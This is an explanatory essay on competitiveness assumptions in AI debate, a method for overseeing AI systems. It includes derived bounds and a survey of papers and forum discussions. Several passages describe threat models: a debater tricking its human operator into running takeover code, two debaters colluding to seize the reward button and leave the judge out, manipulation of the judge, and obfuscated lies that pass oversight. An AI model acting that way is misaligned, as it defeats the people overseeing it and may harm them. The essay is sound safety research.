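# Competitiveness assumptions in debate-based safety guarantees

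## Debate as oversight and the two assumptions about its debaters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot evaluate unaided. One model, the proposer, puts forward an answer or an action and defends it. A second model, the challenger, earns its reward by showing that the proposal is wrong or poor. A judge, either a human or a weaker model, decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and theorists have since proved that under certain rules it leads a judge to correct answers. Any such guarantee requires that the proposer can successfully defend some good action and that the challenger can refute any poor one. The theorems can be correct even if real models can do neither.

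### Work that people cannot check

Irving and colleagues start from what a human supervisor can do. If a person can perform a task, a model can learn it by imitation. If a person cannot perform it but can recognise a good performance, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip, the model can learn from the person's ratings. Supervision becomes harder when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so the criticism also needs a critic, and so on. In debate, this exchange continues until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

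*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many small decisions, and the instructions leave out some of the rules for making them. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. A supervisor who reads only the paper could easily miss that the agent had done this.

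The board game Go shows why an opponent might help. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman program, is good. But the novice can watch two copies of AlphaZero play the game out from that move, then count the score.

### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, then reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

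The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped listening at this point would pick it. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they have nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

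The judge never hears a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches or how pleasant Alaska is in summer. The complete case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. Two strong debaters should steer that path towards the points that decide the answer. A debater that changes its answer loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob would have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

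Each debater here has its own answer, so each is both a proposer and a challenger. For the proposal to visit Bali, Bob is the proposer, Alice is the challenger, and the passport is her objection. The analysis is easier with the roles separated, so the discussion below treats the holiday example only as a proposal to visit Bali that a challenger attacks.

Debate relies heavily on its zero-sum reward. Giving both debaters extra reward when both behave honestly would require a definition of honesty, which nobody has, and Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post, extends the warning to several other changes that look helpful but might break the mechanism. The debate itself is part of training. Once training is over, the model can give its opening answer without a challenger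 examining it.

### The central claim, split in two

Irving and colleagues argue that the usefulness of debate depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They support the claim with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits and a proof that ideal debaters can lead a judge with modest computing power to the right answer on any problem in the very large class PSPACE.

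The challenger has to expose any lie in the proposal or its defence, and the proposer has to expose any lie in an objection to a good proposal. The central claim covers both tasks together, but it helps to consider them separately because a debater may succeed at one and fail at the other.

Suppose that every action has a true value, which the judge cannot observe. An action is near-optimal if its value falls short of the best available by at most a stated margin ε, and poor if it falls short by more than the guarantee should tolerate. Proposer competitiveness is the assumption that there is some near-optimal action that the proposer, with its resources, can defend against any challenger of the allowed strength. Challenger competitiveness is the assumption that the challenger, with its resources, can refute any poor action, however the proposer defends it.

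The second assumption demands more than the first. The proposer needs to be able to defend only one good holiday, even if it loses on all the other good ones, whereas the challenger must be able to refute every bad one. A single bad action that nobody can refute breaks the second assumption, and training the proposer to win gives it a strong incentive to find one.

Suppose first that only proposer competitiveness fails. Bali is an excellent choice and the expedited passport service exists, but the proposer cannot convince the judge that the service exists, and the same thing happens with every other good destination. The challenger wins each time, and good actions are abandoned. If people debate each proposal before acting on it, the system is less useful because the traveller stays at home. If they rely on the trained model's opening answer, the result is worse, because training does not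 reward good answers when the proposer loses whatever it says.

Now suppose that only challenger competitiveness fails. The proposer falsely claims that there is an expedited service, and the challenger cannot show otherwise, so the bad proposal survives. The proposer could also have won with a good destination, but for the same reward, so it gains nothing by doing so. This failure is the more dangerous of the two. Irving and colleagues make a similar distinction for questions that are too hard for the judge, where an honest admission of ignorance does no harm but a successful lie could be disastrous. They would have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it, although debate would also be useless if admitting ignorance always won.

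The central claim does not quite establish the first assumption. Every destination has real drawbacks, and "Alaska is colder on average" is true. A challenger may beat a good proposal with a true objection that the judge weighs too heavily, leaving the proposer no falsehood to refute. Both assumptions are therefore partly about the judge, who decides whether a defence or refutation succeeds. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives an example much like the holiday one, choosing a restaurant for dinner, in which misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

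*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a looser version of the claim, assuming that telling the truth is easier for the agent than lying. This version compares two options for the proposer and leaves out the challenger. The paper also raises two good questions about the original claim: whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

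Making the debaters equally strong removes one way the second assumption can fail. Irving and colleagues note that a proposer much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, and their remedy is to use the same network for both sides. Equal strength does not help against an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. *Debate update* reports that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments in trials with human debaters and judges.

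### What a proof can promise

Theorists express the same two demands as properties of a protocol, which consists of the debate's rules and the strategies an honest debater should follow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a typical definition with two numbers, c above one half and s below it. The protocol has completeness c if an honest proposer of a correct claim gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever the challenger does. It has soundness s if an honest challenger of an incorrect claim keeps the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever the proposer does. With c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins. The definition allows the dishonest side unlimited computing time but requires the honest side to win within a stated limit.

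Completeness corresponds to proposer competitiveness, and soundness to challenger competitiveness. A proof can show that a winning strategy exists and how much computation it requires, but not that a particular trained model has found it. Competitiveness therefore remains an assumption even for protocols with proofs.

"Whatever the proposer does" is also ambiguous. The challenger might have one strategy that beats every defence, or a different winning reply to each. Take a traveller for whom Bali is a poor choice because the ordinary passport service is too slow and the express service costs too much. The proposer recommends Bali anyway, claiming that the passport will arrive in time and that the trip fits the budget. It has one of the two services in mind but does not say which. The claim about timing is false if it means the ordinary service, and the claim about the budget is false if it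 means the express service. The challenger has time for only one move. In the table, 1 is a win for the challenger and 0 a win for the proposer.

| Service the proposer has in mind | Challenger checks the arrival date | Challenger checks the budget | Challenger asks which service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (too slow) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Express (too expensive) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving aside the last column, the challenger has a winning check against each plan, so Bali loses if the proposer commits to a plan and the challenger then replies to it. This is the Stackelberg condition, in which one player has a winning reply to each strategy of the other, and the reply may depend on that strategy. The name comes from games in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. But neither check wins against both plans, so a challenger that does not know the proposer's habits has to guess.

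In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy; in an approximate equilibrium, neither can gain more than a stated amount by doing so. With only the first two columns available, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, and the proposer then wins half of the debates in which it argues for a bad holiday. The Stackelberg condition held only because the proposer had to settle on one plan, and when it can choose its plan by a coin toss, no check succeeds more than half the time.

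The last column gives the challenger a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. Asking which service the proposer means exposes a false claim under either plan, so the challenger can use this strategy without knowing anything about the proposer. The question does not hurt honest proposers, because someone proposing a feasible trip can answer it.

Li and colleagues hold that dominant strategies are much easier to train towards, and more stable, than strategies that satisfy only the Stackelberg condition. The example in the table may explain why. A challenger that trains against a proposer with the ordinary service in mind learns to check dates. The proposer then does better by switching to the express service, so the challenger has to learn to check budgets, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Irving and colleagues feared a related cycle in which both debaters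 become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer practise, which makes lying advantageous again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles but is not guaranteed to.

This distinction separates two of the main theoretical results. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves a guarantee that holds on average over a distribution of questions, at approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the proposer leads. The protocol of Li and colleagues makes honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters on each individual question.

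### Two meanings of "competitive"

In the two assumptions, a "competitive" debater is one that can win when it is on the right side. In AI safety, the word also commonly describes a safe method that produces systems that perform about as well as those built without the safety measures. Irving and colleagues use this second sense when they write that they want safe approaches to be competitive with unsafe alternatives. They hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as strong as unrestricted AI.

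The paper also gives reasons for doubt, since playing the debate game well may take more model capacity than just knowing the answer, and human judgments are slow to collect. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), says that debaters use more computation than models trained to answer directly, so debate might lose out to cheaper and less safe methods. But the paper suggests that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think in any case, and that answers nobody can explain may not be worth having.

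In 2020, Michael Cohen and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, discussed whether debate could be safe without being competitive, in Cohen's forum post *The “AI Debate” Debate* and Christiano's comments on it. Cohen's main fear was that a debater might win by tricking the human operator into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in its favour. He thought an opposing debater would offer little protection, since it would have the same incentive. He proposed starting with very short debates and lengthening them until they became useful, or sealing the human judge in a box and ending the debate when the judge leaves it. If that danger could be contained, he did not consider the other worries, such as judges who cannot follow the arguments, existential, because people could run debates, see whether they worked, and then adjust the method or abandon it.

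Christiano had two objections. The first was that research at this stage is meant to map out the plausible approaches to alignment, so a method's viability matters as much as its safety. The second, more fundamental objection was that debate is supposed to produce honest answers that can match a potential malicious agent, and supervisors need those answers to keep that agent from causing harm. If the honest answers fall short, humans are again trying to oversee something much smarter than themselves. Christiano later argued that debate relies on aligned agents to guide training, and that if those agents are too weak, the agent being trained will in the limit converge on an equilibrium where it kills its operators. Cohen's separate notion of safety would matter mostly if one project were far ahead of the rest, because otherwise another project's AI would probably do the damage first.

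Cohen accepted the first objection but resisted the second, arguing that "safe" should be usable to describe an AI that is not trying to kill anyone, whether or not it can also defend against other AIs. Cohen also thought the leading one or two projects might well be some months ahead, perhaps more than a year, but became less confident of this during the discussion. An overseer can match the system it oversees even if the project as a whole cannot match its rivals.

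That last reply seems right, and it draws the distinction between the two meanings of competitiveness. Christiano's argument about training needs overseers that can keep up with the agent they are overseeing, which is close to challenger competitiveness. It does not by itself show that debate must produce systems as capable as a less careful developer's. For that, Christiano relied on a further argument about rival projects, where the two of them disagreed about facts that no analysis of debate can settle.

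Both assumptions describe who wins when the judge decides the debate, so neither addresses Cohen's original fear that a debater might get its reward some other way. Irving and colleagues had considered a similar problem, in which a debater manipulates the judge's mind directly. They proposed keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take many statements and the opponent could win by pointing it out. This works only if the opponent does so before the manipulation succeeds.

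## How the two assumptions bound the chance of a bad action

Debate can keep bad actions rare even if good proposals sometimes lose and bad ones sometimes survive, so neither assumption has to hold perfectly. We can bound the chance of a bad action with a few lines of algebra. The argument is standard for zero-sum games, but its application to the simplest form of debate is worked out here rather than taken from a paper.

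### The derivation

Suppose questions arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the debaters hold one debate on each. An action is bad if its value falls short of that of the best available action by more than a stated margin. The aim is to find an upper limit on p, the probability that the trained proposer names a bad action.

Three quantities determine the limit:

- α measures how far proposer competitiveness falls short. The proposer has a strategy that always names a near-optimal action and wins with probability at least 1 − α, whatever a challenger of the allowed strength does.
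- β does the same for challenger competitiveness. The challenger has a reply that wins with probability at least 1 − β whenever the proposer names a bad action.
- η describes how well training has worked. Neither trained debater could raise its chance of winning by more than η by changing strategy alone, so the two are in an approximate equilibrium.

If the proposer switched to the good strategy, it would win at least 1 − α of its debates. Switching would raise its overall win rate by at most η, so that rate must already be at least 1 − α − η.

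Suppose the challenger switched to its refuting reply. The proposer would then win with a bad proposal with probability at most β. At worst, it would win every debate over its other proposals, so its overall win rate would be at most pβ + (1 − p), or 1 − p(1 − β). The challenger would gain at most η by switching. Because the game is zero-sum, the proposer would lose at most η, so its current win rate is at most 1 − p(1 − β) + η.

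The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one, so 1 − α − η ≤ 1 − p(1 − β) + η. Rearranging gives

p ≤ (α + 2η) / (1 − β).

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves a bound in the same way. Its proposer is called the prover and its challenger the estimator, and they earn graded payoffs instead of a win or a loss. If K is the payoff that honesty secures, completeness implies that a prover that switched to honesty would average at least (1 − 2ε)K. Soundness implies that if the prover answers wrongly with probability γ, the estimator has a reply that limits the prover's payoff to (1 − γ)K plus a small error. As above, approximate equilibrium adds slack to both bounds, which gives γ < 5ε. The slack must be smaller than εK, so the smaller K is, the closer training has to come to an exact equilibrium.

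### Some numbers

If α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and η = 0.02, then p is at most 0.09 / 0.8 = 0.1125, or about one proposal in nine.

This bound also limits expected regret. If values run from 0 to 1 and "bad" means more than 0.1 below the best, a bad action has regret of at most 1 and any other action at most 0.1. Expected regret is therefore at most 0.1125 × 1 + 0.8875 × 0.1, or about 0.20. About half of that comes from the 0.1 margin and would remain even if the proposer never named a bad action.

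The table shows what happens when one quantity at a time gets worse.

| What fails | α | β | η | Limit on p | Limit on expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1125 | 0.20 |
| Good actions are hard to defend | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.675 | 0.71 |
| Bad actions are hard to refute | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Bad actions are harder still to refute | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 | none | none |
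| Training stops far from equilibrium | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5625 | 0.61 |

In the fourth row the formula gives 1.8, which doesn't limit the probability of a bad action because no probability can exceed 1. Cutting β from 0.2 to zero only lowers the limit from 0.1125 to 0.09, but when β is near 1, a small increase can push the limit above 1 and remove the guarantee.

The limit is below 1 only if α + β + 2η is less than 1. A judge who always sides with the challenger makes β zero but α 1. One who always sides with the proposer makes α zero but β 1, and one who tosses a coin makes both one half. α + β is 1 in all three cases, so none of these judges gives any guarantee. A lenient or harsh judge who satisfies one assumption at the expense of the other is therefore not enough.

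One assumption's failure is also easier to notice than the other's. If good actions are hard to defend, the proposer may start losing, which developers will notice, but if bad actions are hard to refute, they may notice nothing. Developers can measure the proposer's win rate, W, and the second half of the derivation alone then gives p ≤ (1 − W + η) / (1 − β), which does not depend on α. A proposer that wins 93% of its debates could be naming bad actions up to 11% of the time when β is 0.2, and up to 90% when β is 0.9.

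*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends judging the success of training by the prover's average payoff. This is sound advice where a proof bounds β. Without such a proof, developers would have to estimate β from actions they already know to be bad, and these are scarce in the fields where people need debate.

### What α, β and η contain

The bound has no separate term for the judge's mistakes because α and β already include them. If both debaters argue flawlessly but the judge gets a random tenth of verdicts wrong in each direction, then α and β are both 0.1, and with η = 0.02 the limit on p is about 0.16. Systematic mistakes are worse, because β must hold for any action the proposer might name. If the judge reliably misjudges one kind of bad action, β is close to 1 however well the judge handles the rest.

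The limit on p also applies to an average over questions, so the bad actions may all occur on one kind of question. Take η = 0, and suppose that one question in sixteen is hard, meaning that even the best defence of a good action wins only 20% of the time, while on the other fifteen it always wins. The average is 95%, so α is 0.05. If bad actions on the hard questions also win 20% of the time, β is 0.2 and the proposer wins just as often by naming a bad action on every hard question. If it does, p is 0.0625, which is the formula's upper limit. A user who asked only hard questions would then get bad advice every time.

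In the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the researchers wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. By October, Li and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had a guarantee for individual questions. It covers arguments that tolerate small errors in their supporting claims.

The size of β depends on the order in which the players choose. In the passport example, β appears to be zero and p at most 0.09, given the challenger's two checks. But if the proposer tosses a coin to choose between its plans, β is actually 0.5, and the limit on p doubles to 0.18. In the derivation, the challenger's reply can depend on the proposer's strategy, but it has to beat the strategy the proposer actually uses, including any randomness in it.

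The order matters for the proposer when it has to commit first, as the prover does, because a challenger can then adapt to the new strategy. A defence that beats only the current challenger is therefore not enough. The honest prover meets this stricter requirement because it wins against an estimator of any size. By contrast, the proof constructs the estimator only after fixing the prover's strategy.

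A small η is a strong assumption, because η has to cover the gain from the good defence and the refuting reply even if they never came up in training. A challenger that could in principle refute every bad action, but has not learned how, has a small β and a large η. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves a similar bound for debaters that learn over many rounds, in which the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

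The guarantee can be no better than the best action that the proposer can defend to the judge. If an action wins 95% of the time against any challenger, no challenger can refute it 80% of the time. So if the best defensible action falls 0.3 short of the best available, an action must fall short by at least 0.3 to count as bad. With the other numbers unchanged, p is still at most 0.1125, but the limit on expected regret rises from 0.20 to about 0.38.

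### Why a bad action should be refutable at all

The algebra takes β as given and gives no reason to expect that a bad action has a flaw a challenger can show to a person.

One reason comes from a thought experiment in Armstrong (2019), *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, which uses "hellworld" for a world that has very low value by human standards but might still look irresistibly good. Armstrong thought a hellworld could be bad in ways too complex to describe to us, particularly since a long enough explanation might change our values. But he argued that a trustworthy AI could always summarise the problem by naming the value that the world violates and showing how that value follows from whatever procedure we accept for working out what we value. Human values come from humans, so it is hard to see how a world could violate them if nobody could ever trace the violation back to humans.

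One commenter on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* objected that people can know a work of art is bad without being able to say why, and that mathematics contains true statements that have no proof. Armstrong replied that this was what he feared. Another commenter doubted that anyone could detect suffering that a superintelligence had deliberately hidden. Armstrong's argument also assumes a trustworthy AI, which he was very sceptical of getting, whereas debate is supposed to work with debaters that only want to win.

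Abram Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, tried to close this gap with two assumptions. The first is that every sufficiently bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation that shows a person why the proposal is bad. Training a model to produce defeaters would not be enough, because it would learn to argue convincingly against anything, and no source of truth separates real defeaters from fakes. So he also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters, as do bad replies to those, at every level. If a debater can expect its opponent to expose a fake, using one is a poor strategy.

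The first assumption is a reason to expect a small β. The second is a reason to expect a small α, because a proposer with a good action can defeat a fake objection to it.

Demski describes a more realistic judge than the perfect but slow one in the complexity proofs. He imagines a person who is choosing a delivery route and approves any route the AI calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking the distances. This is a silly mistake, but the person can correct it once someone explains it. Debate helps such a judge if most of their mistakes are like this one.

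Another commenter found a gap in the argument. A refutation works only if someone can describe the flaw in simple terms and the judge sees that the description fits the case. Demski's assumption covers only the first condition, and if the judge does not accept the description, β stays as high as before. This objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to Armstrong's summaries, which might rely on a theory of human values that the judge has never encountered.

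### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah replied under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that Demski's assumptions amount to a form of factored cognition, the more familiar idea that people can answer a hard question by breaking it into smaller ones. The strong version requires that a person can find the breakdown. The weak version requires only that a tree of smaller questions exists in which a person can verify every answer at the bottom, and each higher answer given the answers below it. Shah thinks debate needs the weak version and debaters strong enough to find the tree.

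He then tried to build such a tree out of defeaters. The best objection to each answer goes beneath it, followed by the best reply to that objection, and so on. The person trusts that the debaters have found the best objection at each step.

Demski answered with a question about what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose the answer is fish, but no evidence about it survives. "Fish" is then correct, but no argument of any length supports it. An opponent could fairly object that the proposer had given no reason. Defeaters let a judge reject bad arguments, but they do not guarantee that every true answer has a good argument. Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions do not imply weak factored cognition. He also said that in this case we should want a debate to answer that nobody can know, which is the best answer a proposer could defend.

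Shah's second point held up in the discussion. If every argument has a defeater, including the honest ones, then nothing that happens in the game separates honest arguments from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. The formula gives the same result. If the last speaker always wins, then α is 1 and β is 0 when the challenger speaks last, and α is 0 and β is 1 when the proposer does. If the debate stops at random, each might be about one half. In all these cases α + β is 1, so the formula puts no limit on p.

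So the defeater argument must also assume that at least some good arguments have no convincing defeater. Demski was reluctant to grant this because he had no strong reason to think that people are so hard to fool. He preferred to assume that a convincing objection to a good argument exists but is harder to find than an honest one. Under that assumption, the argument can only be about what debaters come across in training, since perfect players would find every such objection. Demski wrote that spelling this out somewhat lowered his confidence in debate, because such assumptions are hard to check.

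The rules of the debate also matter. Demski imagined a proposer who says that 2 + 2 is 4 and splits the sum into smaller steps. The opponent ignores the steps and argues that 2 + 2 must be 5, because 2 + 3 is 6. When asked to defend that, it offers another sum of the same kind, and it can continue until the debate runs out of time. Shah preferred rules under which each side has to attack a particular step of the other's argument. Under such rules, an honest proposer whose argument is short enough will reach a step that the judge can check.

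### Why the reward has to be zero-sum

The derivation used the zero-sum reward at one step, to get from the challenger's small gain to a small loss for the proposer. If the reward is not zero-sum, a challenger may have nothing to gain by exposing a bad action, and the limit on p no longer holds even though β is small.

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtech Kovarik describes a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater points out the flaw. If the designers penalise both sides for an inconclusive debate, a seemingly sensible way to encourage clarity, the debater keeps quiet.

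Opposed rewards also guard against collusion across many debates. Irving and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, remembering past debates does not change how the debaters should play, because neither can help the other without hurting itself.

Demski argued for the opposite conclusion. In his version, the judge assesses the debate after each turn, giving a debater 1 point for an apparently decisive defeater and taking 2 points from its opponent. He wanted beaten debaters to concede. Let q be the chance that the debate stops after a given turn. If the penalty were only 1 point, a beaten debater that told a convincing lie would gain 1 point and lose it again with probability 1 − q, so it would always gain from lying, by an average of q. With a penalty of 2, the average is 2q − 1, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

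The larger penalty also applies to honest challengers. A challenger earns 1 point for exposing a lie but loses 2 if the liar replies convincingly, so it should stay silent whenever it thinks a convincing reply is more likely than not. Shah pointed out that the first debater could then open with a lie and the second would concede. Demski acknowledged that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring rule.

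Opposed rewards are not quite enough either. A commenter on Kovarik's post observed that two agents with opposite goals may still cooperate if they have different beliefs. Suppose one agent believes a piece of food is chocolate, and the other, who hates the first, believes it is poison. Both want the first agent to eat it. Training might likewise give one debater the goal of having a finger press the reward button and the other the goal of having current flow beneath the button. They could then agree on a plan that achieves both goals and leaves the judge out. Kovarik replied that using two copies of the same model removes most such cases, but he treated keeping the debaters focused on the judge's verdict as a separate problem that any advanced AI would pose.

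### Does skill favour the truth?

Whether stronger debaters make α and β smaller depends on what they get better at. Suppose a debate has three moves: a proposal, an objection and a reply. A debater on the right side finds a convincing true argument with probability h, and a debater on the wrong side independently finds a convincing false one with probability f. A good proposal loses if the challenger finds a false objection and the proposer finds no true reply, so α = f(1 − h). A bad proposal loses if the challenger finds a true objection and the proposer finds no false reply, so 1 − β = h(1 − f).

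With h = 0.9 and η = 0.02, the limit on p is 0.11 when f is 0.3 and 0.28 when f is 0.6. When f is also 0.9, there is no limit. Greater skill presumably raises both h and f, and if both approach 1 together, the guarantee fails even though the honest debater nearly always has a good argument.

Sceptics of debate point to how people argue in public, where a short, attractive falsehood often beats a true explanation that takes a chapter of economics. One commenter on Demski's post gave the example of street arguments about whether the universe needs a creator, in which both sides have an endless supply of short replies that sound right. He suggested that lies may outnumber truths, which would give a liar more to choose from. He also imagined a student who knows quantum mechanics only from popular accounts and has a week with two superintelligent tutors to prepare for a test. One tutor wants the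 student to do well and the other wants the student to fail. He expected the student to do badly because the student would not know which tutor was which.

A similar worry applies to markets. Competition may drive the price of a snack down to its production cost, but if customers overestimate how much they will enjoy it, an efficient market will supply too much of it. Competition likewise makes debaters better at persuading the judge, but what persuades a biased judge will differ from the truth.

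These comparisons are suggestive, but public argument lacks most of what is supposed to make debate work. Nobody has to answer the strongest objection, many participants have goals other than being right, and an idea can spread among people who never hear the rebuttal. The student also has a harder task than a judge, who only has to settle one disputed point rather than learn a whole subject.

The length of true explanations is harder to dismiss. The honest side only has to defend one step, but its opponent chooses which one. If each step has a 5% chance of being open to a false objection that the judge will believe, a five-step explanation has at least one weak point 23% of the time, and a twenty-step explanation 64% of the time. For the twenty-step explanation, a challenger that always finds the weak point would make α equal to 0.64. With β and η as in the first example, the limit on p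 would then rise from 0.11 to 0.85.

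## Small models: available arguments and limits on persuasion

The last calculation relied on a guess at how often a judge would believe a false objection. Some models of debate are simple enough that we can instead work out the best play for both sides and see who wins. They show how much a debater who is right depends on having enough arguments available and on the judge drawing the right conclusions from them.

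### Revealing the features of a world

Vojtech Kovarik and Ryan Carey built a small model called feature debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* A world in this model is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question is a function of those features, and its correct answer is the function's value, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each states an answer. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N.

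The judge sees only the revealed features but knows how common each kind of world is, and calculates the expected answer from both. A debater's payoff is the distance from its opponent's answer to the judge's final estimate, minus the distance from its own answer to that estimate. Debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. They can mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal. As in the holiday debate, each debater is both proposer and challenger.

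If the answer depends on N features or fewer, either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, and the judge's estimate will equal the true answer whatever the opponent does. In the notation of the general bound, α and β are then both zero.

The honest debater can lose if there is even one more relevant feature than it can reveal. Suppose a trip has four requirements, each equally likely to be met or missing, and each debater can reveal three features. All four requirements are met, so the true answer to "Is the trip feasible?" is 1. The honest debater reveals three of them, while its opponent answers ½ and reveals only irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the hotel. The judge has no evidence about the fourth requirement and settles on ½, so the honest debater loses. With ten requirements, the judge's estimate would be 1/128.

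The result can be even worse when features vary continuously. In the proof in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a requirement holds only if its feature is exactly 1, which has prior probability zero. So if even one requirement is not revealed, the judge's estimate is 0 when the truth is 1.

Neither debater has said anything false, but the debate is a failure of proposer competitiveness if the proposer says that the trip is feasible, and of challenger competitiveness if the proposer says that it is not.

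The failure depends on a naive judge, however. The judge in the model treats the revealed features as though nobody had selected them, a simplification that Kovarik and Carey mention in a footnote. If one of the four requirements had been missing, the opponent could have shown this in a single move, so a judge who noticed that the opponent had not done so would conclude that all four were met.

### Other ways to run out of moves

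A debater can also waste its opponent's moves. For example, the trip may have both a rare problem that would ruin it and an equally rare fix for that problem. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero until the honest debater reveals the fix. If each fix has four parts, the dishonest debater can raise two such problems in two moves, and the honest debater needs eight to answer them. In a debate with ten moves each, that leaves the honest debater only two for its own case.

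Some questions keep the judge uncertain until the end. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of the relevant features are present and 0 otherwise. When each feature is as likely to be present as absent, the judge's estimate stays at ½ until a debater reveals the last one. If features are usually absent, the judge is confident after every move but switches sides each time a debater reveals a feature that is present, which gives whoever speaks last a large advantage.

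Kovarik and Carey suggest using the advantage of speaking last as a warning sign. If optimal debaters' answers can differ by δ, the payoff from speaking last can be as large as δ, and at least one of those answers must be wrong by δ/2 or more. A large effect of speaking order therefore suggests a large error. But a small effect doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because in the example of the four requirements the order makes no difference and the judge is still wrong.

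Debate works better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. The judge can then add up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for a claim to the probability against it. A short debate still favours the side whose case rests on a few strong points. For example, if ten weak points each add 0.5 in favour of a plan and one strong point against it subtracts 2, a judge who starts from even odds and sees all the evidence reaches log-odds of 3, or 95% in favour. If each debater can make only two points, the judge ends at −1, or 27%. Six points each give 73%, and ten give the correct 95%.

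The error also shrinks predictably if some features matter much less than others. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most ½, the second by at most ¼, and so on, and each move reveals one binary digit of a feature. After each debater has made N moves, the error is at most 1/2^√N, with √N rounded down. That limit is 1/8 after nine moves each and about 1/1,000 after a hundred.

### Are the examples artificial?

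One critic of the model wanted debaters to be able to make claims about larger questions and challenge each other's claims. Kovarik agreed that these rules would remove the particular counterexamples. In the trip example, the honest debater could say that everything is in order and challenge its opponent to name something missing. But Kovarik replied that the examples illustrate general difficulties and do not predict which questions will cause trouble in practice. He expected every protocol to limit how long an explanation a debater can get across to a given judge, and he expected claims that need a longer explanation to lose. Debaters would then need a way to argue that a question is too hard to explain, without being able to win every debate that way.

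The critic also saw nothing wrong with a judge being surprised repeatedly in a very surprising world. Kovarik answered that a judge with mistaken expectations could also be surprised repeatedly in an ordinary world. The critic replied that any alignment method has to assume that the information people provide is correct to some extent.

Being able to challenge a claim can greatly shorten the argument needed to settle it. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes there are below a very large number. The proposer states how many primes are in each half of the range, the challenger picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until the judge has only one number to check. Twenty halvings are enough for about a million numbers. But the challenger must know which half contains the error. Feature debate meets this condition by letting both debaters see everything.

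### Rules that reward having more to say

The judge in a feature debate weighs only what the debaters reveal. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, asked how much a judge can gain by choosing the rule that decides the winner. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have been associated with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite aims know every historical case, and the politician has time to check four examples from each.

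Both economists can find four examples, so the politician learns nothing from these alone. But the politician could announce beforehand that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. Although the length of a country's name has nothing to do with productivity, the economist with more cases to choose from is more likely to have some that fit.

In the general model, the truth limits which moves each debater can make. The judge, whom Heckett and Conitzer call the principal, publishes a table that gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of moves. The debaters then make one move each, simultaneously. The error is the probability that the wrong debater wins when both play as well as they can. The proposer should win if the proposal is good and the challenger should win if it is poor, so a low error requires both competitiveness assumptions to hold.

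Their best construction applies when each debater knows which moves the other can make. Before the debate, the principal highlights a small random selection of moves for each side. A highlighted move beats an unhighlighted one. For every pair of highlighted moves, the principal tosses a coin in advance and publishes the winner.
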